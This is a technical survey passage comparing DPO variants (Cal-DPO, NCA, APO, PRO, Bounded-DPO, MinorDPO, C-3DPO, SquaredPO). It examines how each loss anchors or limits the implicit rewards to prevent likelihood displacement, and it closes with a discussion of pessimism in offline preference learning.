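A log-probability can't exceed zero, so a response with a log-probability of -200 under the reference model can't have a log-ratio above +200. The average chosen response in UltraFeedback has a log-probability of -361.5 under the Mistral model that Shen and colleagues measured, so it couldn't reach a target of +500 either. An unreachable target still gives a usable loss, but the gradient pushing the log-ratio up never falls to zero. With a target of +500, the gradient for the first response still has a magnitude of 600 when the response's probability is one.

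Xiao and colleagues give their beta as 0.001 in one appendix, but in another they list a search over 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.1. They also report that a small beta typically works better, so at least some of their results probably come from beta values at which many responses cannot reach the targets.

Small betas also give the weakest protection early in training. In the fixed-gradient example at $\beta = 0.001$, the chosen log-ratio would fall to about -11 before turning around, making the response roughly 40,000 times less likely. In Xiao and colleagues' own runs on UltraFeedback and Reddit summaries, however, the chosen response's reward kept rising under Cal-DPO and stayed positive, while under DPO it fell below zero. Either the gradients in those runs were less aligned than in the example, or the runs used a larger beta.

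### Calibrated to which rewards?

The name refers to calibration against true rewards. Xiao and colleagues call a model calibrated if each response's log-ratio equals its true reward divided by beta. The optimal policy for the reinforcement learning objective has log-ratio $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is the normalizer that cancels in the derivation of DPO, so it is calibrated only if $Z(x)$ is one, which is not generally true. Adding a suitable constant to all the rewards for a prompt would make $Z(x)$ one without changing any preference. But the labels of +1/2 and -1/2 would then have to be the correct rewards after that shift, and nothing in the method ensures this.

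Suppose that half of the reference model's responses are good, with a reward of +1/2, and half are bad, with a reward of -1/2. At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 74, and the optimal log-ratios are +0.69 for good responses and -9.3 for bad ones. The optimal policy doubles the probability of every good response, which is the most it can do because they already make up half of the output. Cal-DPO's target of +5 would make the chosen response 148 times as likely. A model can raise the probability of one good response this much, but not of all of them, so some of the added probability may be taken from good responses outside the data. The targets are exactly right only if about 0.67% of the reference model's responses are good.

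### The two theorems

Xiao and colleagues analyse a version of the loss that averages over all the reference model's responses and uses each one's true reward. Their first theorem states that minimizing its preference term is equivalent to supervised training with each response weighted in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$. They add that, unlike in ordinary supervised training, part of the gradient pushes poor responses down. However, this part is zero in the full average because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. It has an effect only when a batch contains only a few responses, as with preference pairs.

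The second theorem is more ambitious. It states that the averaged loss, multiplied by beta, is an upper bound on the reinforcement learning loss, apart from a constant. The KL divergence from the optimal policy, averaged over the model's own responses, should therefore never exceed

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

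where the first term is the averaged preference loss. A case with two responses contradicts this. Let both have a reward of zero, so the reference model is already optimal, and let it write the second response with probability $e^{-20}$, about two in a billion. A model that writes each response half the time has a KL divergence of about 9.3 from the optimum. The supposed upper bound is only 0.69 + 0.48 = 1.17.

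The proof wrongly replaces a squared error summed over all responses with an average over the reference model's responses, in which the second response has almost no weight. Regression on responses that the reference model tends to write can't limit what happens to those it rarely writes. Song and colleagues found the same problem in DPO.

Even a corrected theorem would not cover the loss used in practice, which gives every pair the same labels. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* explains that a preference alone doesn't show whether both responses are good and worth imitating, or both are poor and better unlearned. In either case, Cal-DPO raises the preferred response's implicit reward and lowers the other's. If the true rewards are -3 and -4, its labels have the right gap but the wrong level for both responses.

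Actual ratings could replace the labels in Cal-DPO. One of the losses in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* instead adds a squared error between the margin and the difference in ratings. The ratings can be less accurate for this loss, because a rater who is uniformly too generous still gets the differences right. But like that paper's hinge penalties, it doesn't hold either log-ratio at a fixed value.

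### How much Cal-DPO improves the model

Xiao and colleagues trained a Mistral-based model with 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The table gives accuracy in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, mostly about format.

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.1 | 21.8 | 34.9 |
| IFEval | 3.2 | 10.5 | 21.7 |
| ARC | 58.3 | 61.3 | 63.2 |
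| MATH | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

On GSM8K, DPO lowered the model's score and Cal-DPO raised it, leaving them 13 points apart. That gap is more than seven standard errors, so the choice of problems can't explain it. MATH is too hard for these models to be informative. Cal-DPO beats the best alternative method there by about a quarter of a percentage point, which Xiao and colleagues describe as a relative gain of 12.5%.

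However, fixed absolute rewards may not be the cause of the GSM8K gain. The comparison included a hinge loss, $\max(0,\ 1 - \beta(u - v))$, which depends only on the gap $u - v$ and so, like DPO, lets $u$ and $v$ shift together freely. It scored 33.7%, within sampling error of Cal-DPO. The hinge loss stops widening the gap once it reaches $1/\beta$, which is also the gap between Cal-DPO's two targets. The GSM8K gain could therefore come mainly from stopping at a finite gap. Cal-DPO still beat the hinge loss by 9 points on IFEval and 8 on ARC.

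The DPO baseline also looks weak. Guo and colleagues started from another fine-tuned Mistral model of the same size, and plain DPO raised its IFEval score from 2.4% to 19.2%. They tried five betas and used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a tenth of the rate that Xiao and colleagues list. Xiao and colleagues also print sample dialogues from a different, smaller model, in which DPO's answers often end in near-repetitions ("I'm not a good match for you"). This would be consistent with too much training, though they say they tuned every baseline thoroughly.

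The differences are smaller on tasks that GPT-4 judged. Cal-DPO won 59.4% of comparisons against the preferred summaries in the Reddit dataset, and DPO won 57.6%. Against the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogues, Cal-DPO won 64.6% and DPO won 59.4%.

### Deriving a target instead of assigning one

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, obtain a level for the rewards from a classification task. A response comes with equal probability from the optimal policy or from the reference model, and a classifier has to estimate which. The correct probability for the optimal policy is $\pi^*/(\pi^* + \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which equals $\sigma(r)$ if $r$ is the logarithm of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Because the classifier judges one response at a time, shifting every reward changes its answers. For preference pairs, noise contrastive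 alignment (NCA) uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The first term raises the chosen response's reward, and the second lowers it with half the weight. They balance when $\sigma(r_w) = 2/3$, which corresponds to a reward of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The rejected response's reward has no target value, and the downward push on it weakens as it falls.

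This is the optimal log-ratio from the half-good, half-bad example, which fits because one of the two responses in a pair is good. But in practice, Chen and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by $\beta$ to get the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward of 0.69 requires a log-ratio of 6.9, so the chosen response would become about 1,000 times as likely instead of twice as likely. The derivation also requires $e^{r}$ to average exactly one over the reference model's responses. When $\beta$ is below one, only the reference model satisfies this condition, because the average is less than one for every other model.

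The loss still works well as an anchor. Model A's chosen response has a reward of -1, and at $\beta = 0.1$ NCA pushes it up with a weight of 0.060 while pushing the rejected one down with only 0.0001. Model B's chosen response, at +1, is above the target and gets a slight downward push. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows how to select this loss in Hugging Face's TRL library, but it wrongly attributes the prevention of collapse to the two terms that penalize high rewards. The term $-\log\sigma(r_w)$ supports the chosen response, and the second term only limits how far it rises.

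NCA also accepts more than two rated responses per prompt. Each of the $K$ responses gets a share $w_i$ of the total weight, computed from the ratings, and the loss is balanced when its reward is $\log(Kw_i)$. Rewards therefore rise for responses with an above-average share and fall for those with a below-average share. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on all four rated responses per prompt in UltraFeedback. It scored 7.52 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for DPO trained on pairs, and won 59.4% of direct comparisons with the DPO model.

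The anchor probably doesn't explain much of that gain. A companion loss, InfoNCA, scored 7.63 and won 56.9% using the same ratings but comparing only relative rewards. InfoNCA reduces to DPO when there are two responses and one clear winner. The evidence for the anchor itself comes from training on pairs alone. Chen and colleagues report that, in this setting, NCA kept the chosen response's likelihood from falling and clearly beat DPO on math and coding.

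### A zero point that moves

Removing NCA's upper limit on the chosen reward leaves an ordinary binary classifier, which learns to give chosen responses positive rewards and rejected ones negative rewards. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, show that its loss is always larger than DPO's:

$$-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) < -\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)$$

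Lowering the right side therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. The right side has an extra $e^{-r_w} + e^{r_l}$ inside the logarithm, which is large when the chosen response's reward is negative. This penalty makes the classifier an anchor, but Jung and colleagues treat it as an error to reduce. To reduce it, they subtract a shift $\delta$ from both rewards. The best shift for one pair is the midpoint, $(r_w + r_l)/2$, but in training they use a moving average of the model's rewards on good and bad responses.

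Shifting the rewards by $\delta$ removes most of the constraint on their absolute values. With the zero point fixed at 0, the classifier's loss is 1.32 for Model A and 0.33 for Model B. With $\delta$ at each pair's midpoint, the shifted rewards are +2.5 and -2.5 for both models, and both losses are 0.16. Using a moving average over the whole dataset as $\delta$ keeps some of the constraint, because the loss still penalizes a chosen response whose reward falls much further than the others. But if all rewards fall together, the zero point falls too.

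Jung and colleagues' experiments suggest that the fixed zero point is a disadvantage. With GPT-4 as judge, the plain classifier did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved it on two datasets and with two models (a 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral), and it then beat DPO in two of the four combinations. But they had already fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses, so there may have been little left to gain from raising those responses' likelihood further. The method is also mainly meant for a different purpose, learning from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without pairs.

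### When the chosen response should fall

Whether a positive reward is the right goal depends on how good the chosen response is compared with what the model would write anyway. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, offer one loss for each case:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

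The first, APO-zero, is for chosen responses that are better than the model's own. It raises the chosen reward and lowers the rejected one, relative to zero. The second, APO-down, is for chosen responses that are worse than the model's own, for example when a strong model trains on pairs written by weaker ones. It lowers both rewards, but lowers the rejected one more. At the start of training, it lowers only the rejected reward, because the two terms in the loss cancel for the chosen response. As the margin grows, the term that supports the chosen response weakens, and the $\sigma(r_w)$ term pushes the chosen reward down.

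APO-down is thus an anchor designed to produce likelihood displacement. Choosing between the two losses requires information that the preference labels don't contain, and a dataset can include pairs suited to each.

One weakness of APO-zero is that its upward push on the chosen response is strongest at a reward of zero and fades if the reward falls far below that. This happens because it uses the sigmoid without a logarithm, and the sigmoid is flat at both ends. Guo and colleagues suspect that the same flatness affects Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a related method that scores single responses against an estimated reference point. In their test with Anthropic's dialogues, the average length of the KTO model's responses rose from 114 to 236 during training, and its win rate fell by 6.6 points.

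### Restoring a missing part of DPO

Guo and colleagues object that supervised and regression terms add signals that the preferences don't contain and may work against the purpose of alignment. They look for the anchor inside DPO instead. For a single pair, their decomposition of the loss amounts to an identity:

$$-\log\sigma(m) = -\frac{m}{2} + \Big[-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)\Big]$$

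The term $-m/2$ raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the rejected one's with constant strength. The bracketed term is a regularizer that penalizes a gap between the two rewards in either direction, regardless of which response was preferred.

In the full version of the theory, the regularizer covers every pair of possible responses, and only the reference model minimizes it. DPO computes the regularizer only for the labelled pair, so shifting both rewards by the same amount leaves it unchanged. Guo and colleagues trace likelihood underdetermination to this simplification. Because the regularizer needs no preference labels, they can extend it to responses outside the data.

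Enumerating those responses is impossible, so proximalized preference optimization (PRO) combines them into a single "hyper response" $H$, whose probability is one minus the probabilities of the labelled responses. The pairwise version of the loss treats each labelled response as tied with $H$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \sum_{y\in\{y_w,\,y_l\}}\Big[\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_y - r_H) + \tfrac12\log\sigma(r_H - r_y)\Big]$$

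If any of these probabilities goes to zero, at least one term goes to infinity, so a best solution exists in which every response keeps some probability. In that solution, the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's is highest for the chosen response, lower for $H$, and lowest for the rejected response. This ratio must average one over the reference model's responses, so with one pair per prompt the chosen response ends up more likely than it started.

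In Liu and colleagues' three-response example, plain DPO lets the probability of the worst response, c, rise to nearly 1. With $\beta = 1$, PRO has a single minimum, and reaching it changes the probabilities of a, b and c from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 to about 0.75, 0.17 and 0.08.

For real text, $H$ contains almost all the probability before and after training, so $r_H$ is almost exactly zero. Guo and colleagues set it to zero in all their reported experiments. PRO then penalizes each implicit reward for moving away from zero, and the rewards settle at about +0.76 and -0.76. PRO is derived very differently from Cal-DPO, but it is in effect a softer version of the same idea.

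The table compares the losses at $\beta = 0.1$. The last two columns give the push on each of Model A's log-ratios, where a minus sign means downward. Common optimizers rescale gradients, so the pushes are best compared within a row.

| Loss | Reward where the chosen response settles | Reward where the rejected response settles | Push on A's chosen response | Push on A's rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
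| DPO | None | None | 0.0007 | -0.0007 |
| Cal-DPO | +0.5 | -0.5 | 30 | 110 |
| NCA | +0.69 | None | 0.060 | -0.0001 |
| Binary classifier, zero point at 0 | None | None | 0.073 | -0.0002 |
| APO-zero | None | None | 0.020 | -0.0002 |
| PRO, with $r_H = 0$ | +0.76 | -0.76 | 0.024 | 0.049 |

For Model A, Cal-DPO and PRO devote more of the update to restoring the rejected response's likelihood than to supporting the chosen response. This is a side effect of two-sided targets, and it also helps the chosen response if the two responses' gradients are well aligned.

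PRO doesn't control how probability is distributed among the responses in the hyper response $H$. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it much less serious than underdetermination, because the total probability of $H$ is fixed and most responses in it start out extremely unlikely. The fixed total is weak reassurance for text, where it is close to one, because a model could move most of its probability from good unlabelled responses to bad ones without changing the total.

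### Results for PRO

Guo and colleagues' UltraFeedback curves show the usual displacement under DPO, while the chosen response's reward stays positive throughout under both NCA and PRO. The table gives each method's best benchmark results over five betas for the Mistral model. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO | NCA | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, % | 8.7 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 20.2 |
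| MT-Bench | 4.87 | 5.52 | 6.03 | 6.06 |
| ARC, % | 51.5 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| IFEval, % | 2.4 | 19.2 | 26.4 | 29.0 |

The clearest gain over DPO is again on IFEval, and it is about as large as in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. PRO is slightly ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval and level with it on ARC, where NCA is 3 points behind both. So the anchored losses don't beat a well-tuned DPO on every benchmark.

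The choice of $\beta$ matters a lot for DPO. When Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogues at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's responses grew much longer during training and its win rate dropped sharply, while PRO's response lengths and win rates stayed nearly constant.

PRO has a separate coefficient for the strength of its regularizer, which one experiment suggests is useful. Guo and colleagues split the dialogue pairs into single responses labelled good or bad and discarded 99% of the good ones. The version of PRO for such labels then won only 5.6% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses, and its output was full of repeated and meaningless tokens. Making beta 10 or 100 times as large didn't fix this, but raising the regularizer's coefficient from 2.5 to 17.5 brought the win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% from the full dataset. When a response's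 log-ratio is already far from zero, beta has little effect on how strongly the regularizer pulls it back relative to the preference signal, whereas the coefficient scales that pull directly. The 57.2% is the best of four settings, which somewhat favours it in the comparison with the full dataset, but the rise from 5.6% is far too large to come from picking the best setting.

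## Can limiting the push against the rejected response protect the chosen one?

Another method keeps the chosen response's part of the DPO loss and limits how much the loss can fall when the rejected response becomes less likely. This is a smaller change than fixed targets, which change the loss for both responses. Plain DPO has no such limit, so Model A could reach a margin of 5 even with a chosen log-ratio of -10. If the rejected response can contribute only a little to the margin, the rest has to come from the chosen response.

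### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues replace the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of its probabilities under the trained and reference models. The trained model's probability gets a mixing weight $\mu$ between 0 and 1 (they write it as lambda), and the reference model's gets $1-\mu$. In terms of the log-ratios $u$ (chosen) and $v$ (rejected), their Bounded-DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta u - \beta\log\!\big(\mu e^{v} + 1 - \mu\big)$$

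Setting $\mu = 1$ gives plain DPO. With a smaller $\mu$, the logarithm can't go below $\log(1-\mu)$, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. At $\mu = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected response can add at most 0.07 to $z$, whereas in DPO Model A's rejected response adds 6 to the margin. Model A's loss is now 1.26 and Model B's is 0.30.

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to $v$ gives the gradient:

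$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[g_w - \omega\,g_l\big], \qquad \omega = \frac{\mu e^{v}}{\mu e^{v} + 1 - \mu}$$

The factor $\omega$ starts at $\mu$ and goes to zero as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. The table shows both pushes for a chosen log-ratio of 0, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.5$.

| Rejected log-ratio | DPO, up and down | Bounded-DPO, up | Bounded-DPO, down |
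|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| -3 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.002 |
| -10 | 0.027 | 0.048 | 0.000002 |
| -50 | 0.0007 | 0.048 | about 0 |

The downward push has almost disappeared once the rejected response is 20 times less likely than under the reference model. That is a very small change for a response of several hundred tokens. Beta doesn't affect where the push fades, because $\omega$ depends on the unscaled log-ratio.

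The upward push on the chosen response, by contrast, stays almost as strong until that response becomes more likely. This probably explains why Cho and colleagues saw the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen responses fall during training, although their loss has no NLL term. In the same demanding Qwen run, the combined probability of the two responses stayed high, whereas it declined under plain DPO. The Bounded-DPO model solved $x^2 + 3 = 12$ correctly, although one of its intermediate lines was false.

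Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the loss has only one minimum, which is the policy that always writes the chosen response. In the three-response example of Liu and colleagues, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, that policy has a loss of 0.62, and the policy that writes the worst response 99% of the time has a loss of 0.86. Under plain DPO, both policies have a loss of zero.

Bounded-DPO can also make the rejected response more likely, as the example with fixed gradients shows. A DPO step in that example lowers the chosen log-probability by 1. The first Bounded-DPO step raises it by 2 but also raises the rejected log-probability by 1, because the weakened downward push on the rejected response no longer outweighs the increase caused by the upward push on the chosen one. As the rejected log-probability rises, $\omega$ grows, and the rejected log-ratio settles at about +0.4.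 The chosen log-probability keeps rising by about 1.4 per step until the upward push fades.

### A floor for one pair

Both log-ratios are zero at the start, so $z = 0$ and the loss is $\log 2$. If the loss on the pair is no higher than that later on, then $z \ge 0$, and

$$u \;\ge\; \log\!\big(\mu e^{v} + 1 - \mu\big) \;\ge\; \log(1-\mu)$$

Exponentiating both ends gives

$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \ge (1-\mu)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)$$

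With a mixing weight of $\mu = 0.5$, the chosen response keeps at least half of its reference probability, so its log-probability falls by at most 0.69. That limit applies to the whole response, not to each token. Plain DPO has no such limit, because $\log(1-\mu)$ goes to minus infinity as $\mu$ approaches 1.

### Why the floor fails for individual pairs in a dataset

The proof requires the loss on this pair to stay at or below its starting value. But training lowers the average loss over many pairs, and since all pairs share the same parameters, a step that lowers the loss on most of them can raise it on one.

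The guarantee weakens badly with just two pairs. Their losses add up to $2\log 2$ at the start. If one loss falls to nearly zero, the other can double without raising the total. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, this allows a chosen log-ratio of about -11.7, which would make the chosen response about 120,000 times less likely than under the reference model. With 100 pairs, the same calculation allows a log-ratio of about -694, which is no protection. Cho and colleagues limit their theory to a single pair and leave the extension to future work.

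A weaker lower bound still holds for the average. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, an average loss of at most $\log 2$ implies that the average of $z$ over the pairs is at least zero. The average chosen log-ratio on the training set therefore can't fall below $\log(1-\mu)$. Most papers plot this average, which should look healthy under Bounded-DPO even if the probabilities of some chosen responses have collapsed.

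### The mixing weight

A larger $\mu$ lowers the floor and makes the downward push last longer. At $\mu = 0.9$, the single-pair floor is a log-ratio of -2.3, and the downward push shrinks to a tenth of the upward push once the rejected response's log-ratio falls to about -4.4. At $\mu = 0.1$, the floor is -0.11, and the downward push is already a tenth of the upward push at the start of training. At $\mu = 0$, the rejected response has no influence.

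In tests on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Cho and colleagues varied only the weight. Every weight they tested beat plain DPO on both IFEval and GSM8K, and 0.5 did best overall. They ran each weight once, and the standard error on GSM8K was about 1.3 points, so the consistent lead over DPO is better evidence for using a mixture than for the value 0.5.

### MinorDPO

Xie and colleagues had already proposed a simpler limit, with no extra hyperparameter. MinorDPO counts the rejected log-ratio only while it is positive:

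$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MinorDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta u - \beta\max(0, v)\big)$$

Once the rejected response is less likely than under the reference model, the downward push stops and only the upward push on the chosen response remains, with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta u)$. Training starts at $v = 0$, where the maximum has a corner, so whether the first step pushes the rejected response down depends on how the software differentiates the maximum there.

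Xie and colleagues argue that annotators who prefer one response don't necessarily consider the other wrong, so DPO's equal and opposite pushes penalize the rejected response too much.

The floor argument gives a stronger guarantee here. If the loss on a pair is no higher than at the start, then $u \ge \max(0, v) \ge 0$, so the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. DPOP uses an explicit penalty to discourage the chosen response from falling below that same level. As before, the argument covers only a single pair, but it also has a version for averages.

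In the example with fixed gradients, MinorDPO holds the rejected response at its reference probability while the chosen one rises by about 1.4 per step. Under DPOP, the chosen response stayed at its reference probability and the rejected one fell by 2.8 per step, so the gap between the two responses grows half as fast under MinorDPO. This fits the warning from Xie and colleagues that MinorDPO may underfit some data. They suggest a higher learning rate, with larger batches to keep training stable.

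The math experiments in the MinorDPO paper are consistent with the floor argument. The rewards of both responses became negative under DPO, while the chosen response's reward became positive under MinorDPO. MinorDPO also had the highest GSM8K score at each of the two learning rates, although DPOP scored higher in some individual settings. The training pairs were nearly identical solutions, and a strong downward push does the most damage on such pairs, so MinorDPO's advantage may be smaller on other data.

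MinorDPO's loss gives no direct incentive to make a rejected response less likely than it was under the reference model, which is a weakness when the model writes that response often. Bounded-DPO does somewhat better because it keeps pushing the probability down below the reference level, though more and more weakly.

### Fixing the pair's combined probability

Neither loss controls where the probability taken from the rejected response goes. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, an earlier version of the C2-DPO paper mentioned above, propose keeping it within the pair:

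$$\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

Under this constraint, the two probabilities can't both rise or both fall. If the margin is positive, the chosen response has gained relative to the rejected one, so the chosen response must be above its reference probability and the rejected one below it. Asadi and colleagues prove the same result for constraints on the sum of any monotonic function of the two probabilities. They also use the logarithm, which gives the penalty on $u + v$ described earlier.

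In one of the paper's examples, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. The loss is lowest when the trained model makes the chosen response 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Both 0.4 and 0.02 and the much smaller pair 0.001 and 0.00005 meet that condition. If the sum of the two probabilities is fixed at its reference value of 0.03, the only solution is about 0.0286 and 0.0014.

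In practice, the constraint becomes a penalty on the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sums. For long responses, one of the two responses usually accounts for almost the whole sum. In the UltraFeedback data that Shen and colleagues measured, for example, rejected responses averaged about 100 lower in log-probability than chosen ones. In a pair with that gap, lowering the rejected response's probability frees almost none for the chosen response, so the penalty holds the chosen response near its reference probability. If the rejected response is the more likely one, the chosen response's probability can rise a great deal.

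Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with each constraint, as a squared and as an absolute penalty, and compared the results with DPO on 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic versions did better, but all four used a penalty weight of 0.0002, and penalties with the same weight can differ in strength. For Model A, the squared penalty on the sum of log-ratios pushes both responses up with a weight of 0.028. The squared penalty on the combined probability pushes up only the chosen response, with a weight of about 0.004, if that response makes up most of the combined probability.

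They also observed that the best models usually made some responses outside the data more likely. If the pair's combined probability is fixed, the total for all other responses is fixed too, so one of them can become more likely only if others become less likely.

### Rescaling the rejected response's reward

*DPO-Shift* multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1, so the push down on the rejected response is $f$ times as strong as the push up on the chosen one. In the example with fixed gradients, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely if $f$ is between 0.6 and 0.83. But a fixed $f$ keeps the ratio of the two pushes constant, and the loss keeps improving as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, so there is no floor like the one in Bounded-DPO.

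Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the rewards of both responses. Their loss, SquaredPO, replaces each log-ratio $t$ in DPO with $t e^{-t}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SquaredPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta u e^{-u} - \beta v e^{-v}\big)$$

A log-ratio of -3 now counts as about -60. The loss therefore becomes small after a much smaller drop in the rejected response's likelihood, although the push against that response at each step is no weaker. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in the paper, and with the chosen log-ratio at zero, DPO needs a rejected log-ratio of -500 for a margin of 5, while SquaredPO needs about -4.7. Because $t e^{-t}$ peaks at $t = 1$, the loss has the odd side effect of pushing a chosen response back down once it is more than 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and pushing a rejected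 response above that level further up.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. SquaredPO still made the chosen responses less likely, but by less than DPO did, and it eliminated the most extreme drops. Of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in every later epoch with DPO, compared with 4.21% with SquaredPO. The table shows each trained model's win rate against the reference model, in percent.

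| Epochs | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8 | 50.8 |
| 2 | 45.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 34.7 | 51.0 |

SquaredPO prevented the damage that DPO did after the first epoch. But its win rate stayed near 50%, which would also be expected if training had stopped changing the model much, so the result is stronger evidence that SquaredPO avoids harming the model than that it improves it.

### No separate force upward

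Limiting the rejected response's contribution removes one reason for the chosen response's probability to fall, but adds no new term to raise it. Under Bounded-DPO and MinorDPO, the only upward push is DPO's own, which can't exceed $\beta$, twice its starting value. If the gradients of other pairs push a chosen response down harder than that, neither loss can stop it. DPOP with a lambda of 5 can push up six times as hard, and an NLL term can be given any weight.

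Even this support depends on placing the limit inside the sigmoid. If a developer instead switched off the rejected response's gradient below some cutoff but still computed the weight from the full margin, Model A would get an upward push of only 0.0007, as in plain DPO.

The push against the rejected response can also be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the early part of DPO training on UltraFeedback, the win rate fell. They then tested controlled DPO, a schedule that gradually shifts weight from the chosen response to the rejected one during training. It beat plain DPO with three models, each trained with three seeds. Bounded-DPO does the opposite on any pair whose rejected response is falling, since its downward push is strongest at the start. The results are compatible, because the schedule changes the push for all pairs at once, while Bounded-DPO reduces it only where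 the rejected response has already fallen. But they suggest that a very small mixing weight would be a poor choice, because it removes most of the push from the first step.

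## Why can a supervised term be read as pessimism?

Developers add the NLL term to make the chosen response more likely, because DPO lets it become less likely. Liu and colleagues derived the same term from pessimism. When the data leave many rewards uncertain, a pessimistic rule chooses the policy that does best under an unfavourable reward still compatible with the data. With some algebra, this rule becomes DPO plus a supervised term. The derivation gives a guarantee about the true reward, but it rests on assumptions that large language models only partly meet.

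### Why a fitted reward misleads

In offline learning, all the data exist before training starts, so the learner can't try out a response and see how people rate it. Suppose 1,000 replies to a question each have a true approval rate of 50%, and four people have rated each one. By luck, about 62 of these replies will have perfect scores. Another reply has a true approval rate of 70%, and 1,000 people have rated it, so its score is close to 70%. A learner that picks the reply with the highest score will pick one of the 62 over this better one.

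A fitted reward model is roughly right about responses like those in the data and can be wrong in either direction about others. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward favours responses whose reward is too high, so the learned reward rises while the true one falls, which is called overoptimization. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, because a dataset that doesn't cover all the alternatives lacks information about what the policy's own choices would lead to.

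Pessimism lowers each estimate by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. If the learner subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from an average of $n$ ratings, the lucky replies drop to 0.5 and the well-tested one only to 0.67, so the learner picks the better reply. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that online learners usually do the opposite. They raise uncertain estimates because trying an uncertain option brings in new data about it. An offline learner gets no such data, so it could not correct a bad choice.

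*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a textbook-style treatment, shows that a pessimistic learner falls short of the best option by an amount that depends only on the uncertainty about that option, however poor the data on the others are. A learner that trusts its estimates, by contrast, needs good data on every option, since a single overrated one can mislead it.

The drawback is that pessimism passes over excellent replies that have few ratings. It also isn't always the better rule in the worst case. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) describes a result for simple choice problems like this one, in which optimistic and pessimistic rules have equally good worst-case guarantees, up to logarithmic factors. The pessimistic rule is better only under a criterion that accounts for how hard the best policy is to learn. For a linear class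 of sequential problems, however, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) proves that its pessimistic method comes close to the best performance any method could guarantee from the same data.

### A reward chosen against the policy

Subtracting a penalty requires a measure of uncertainty for every response, and no one can compute this faithfully for a large language model. Another option is to consider all the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well and judge each policy by the one that is worst for it. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this with a confidence set around the best-fitting reward function. Liu and colleagues replace the boundary of the set with a trade-off:

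$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

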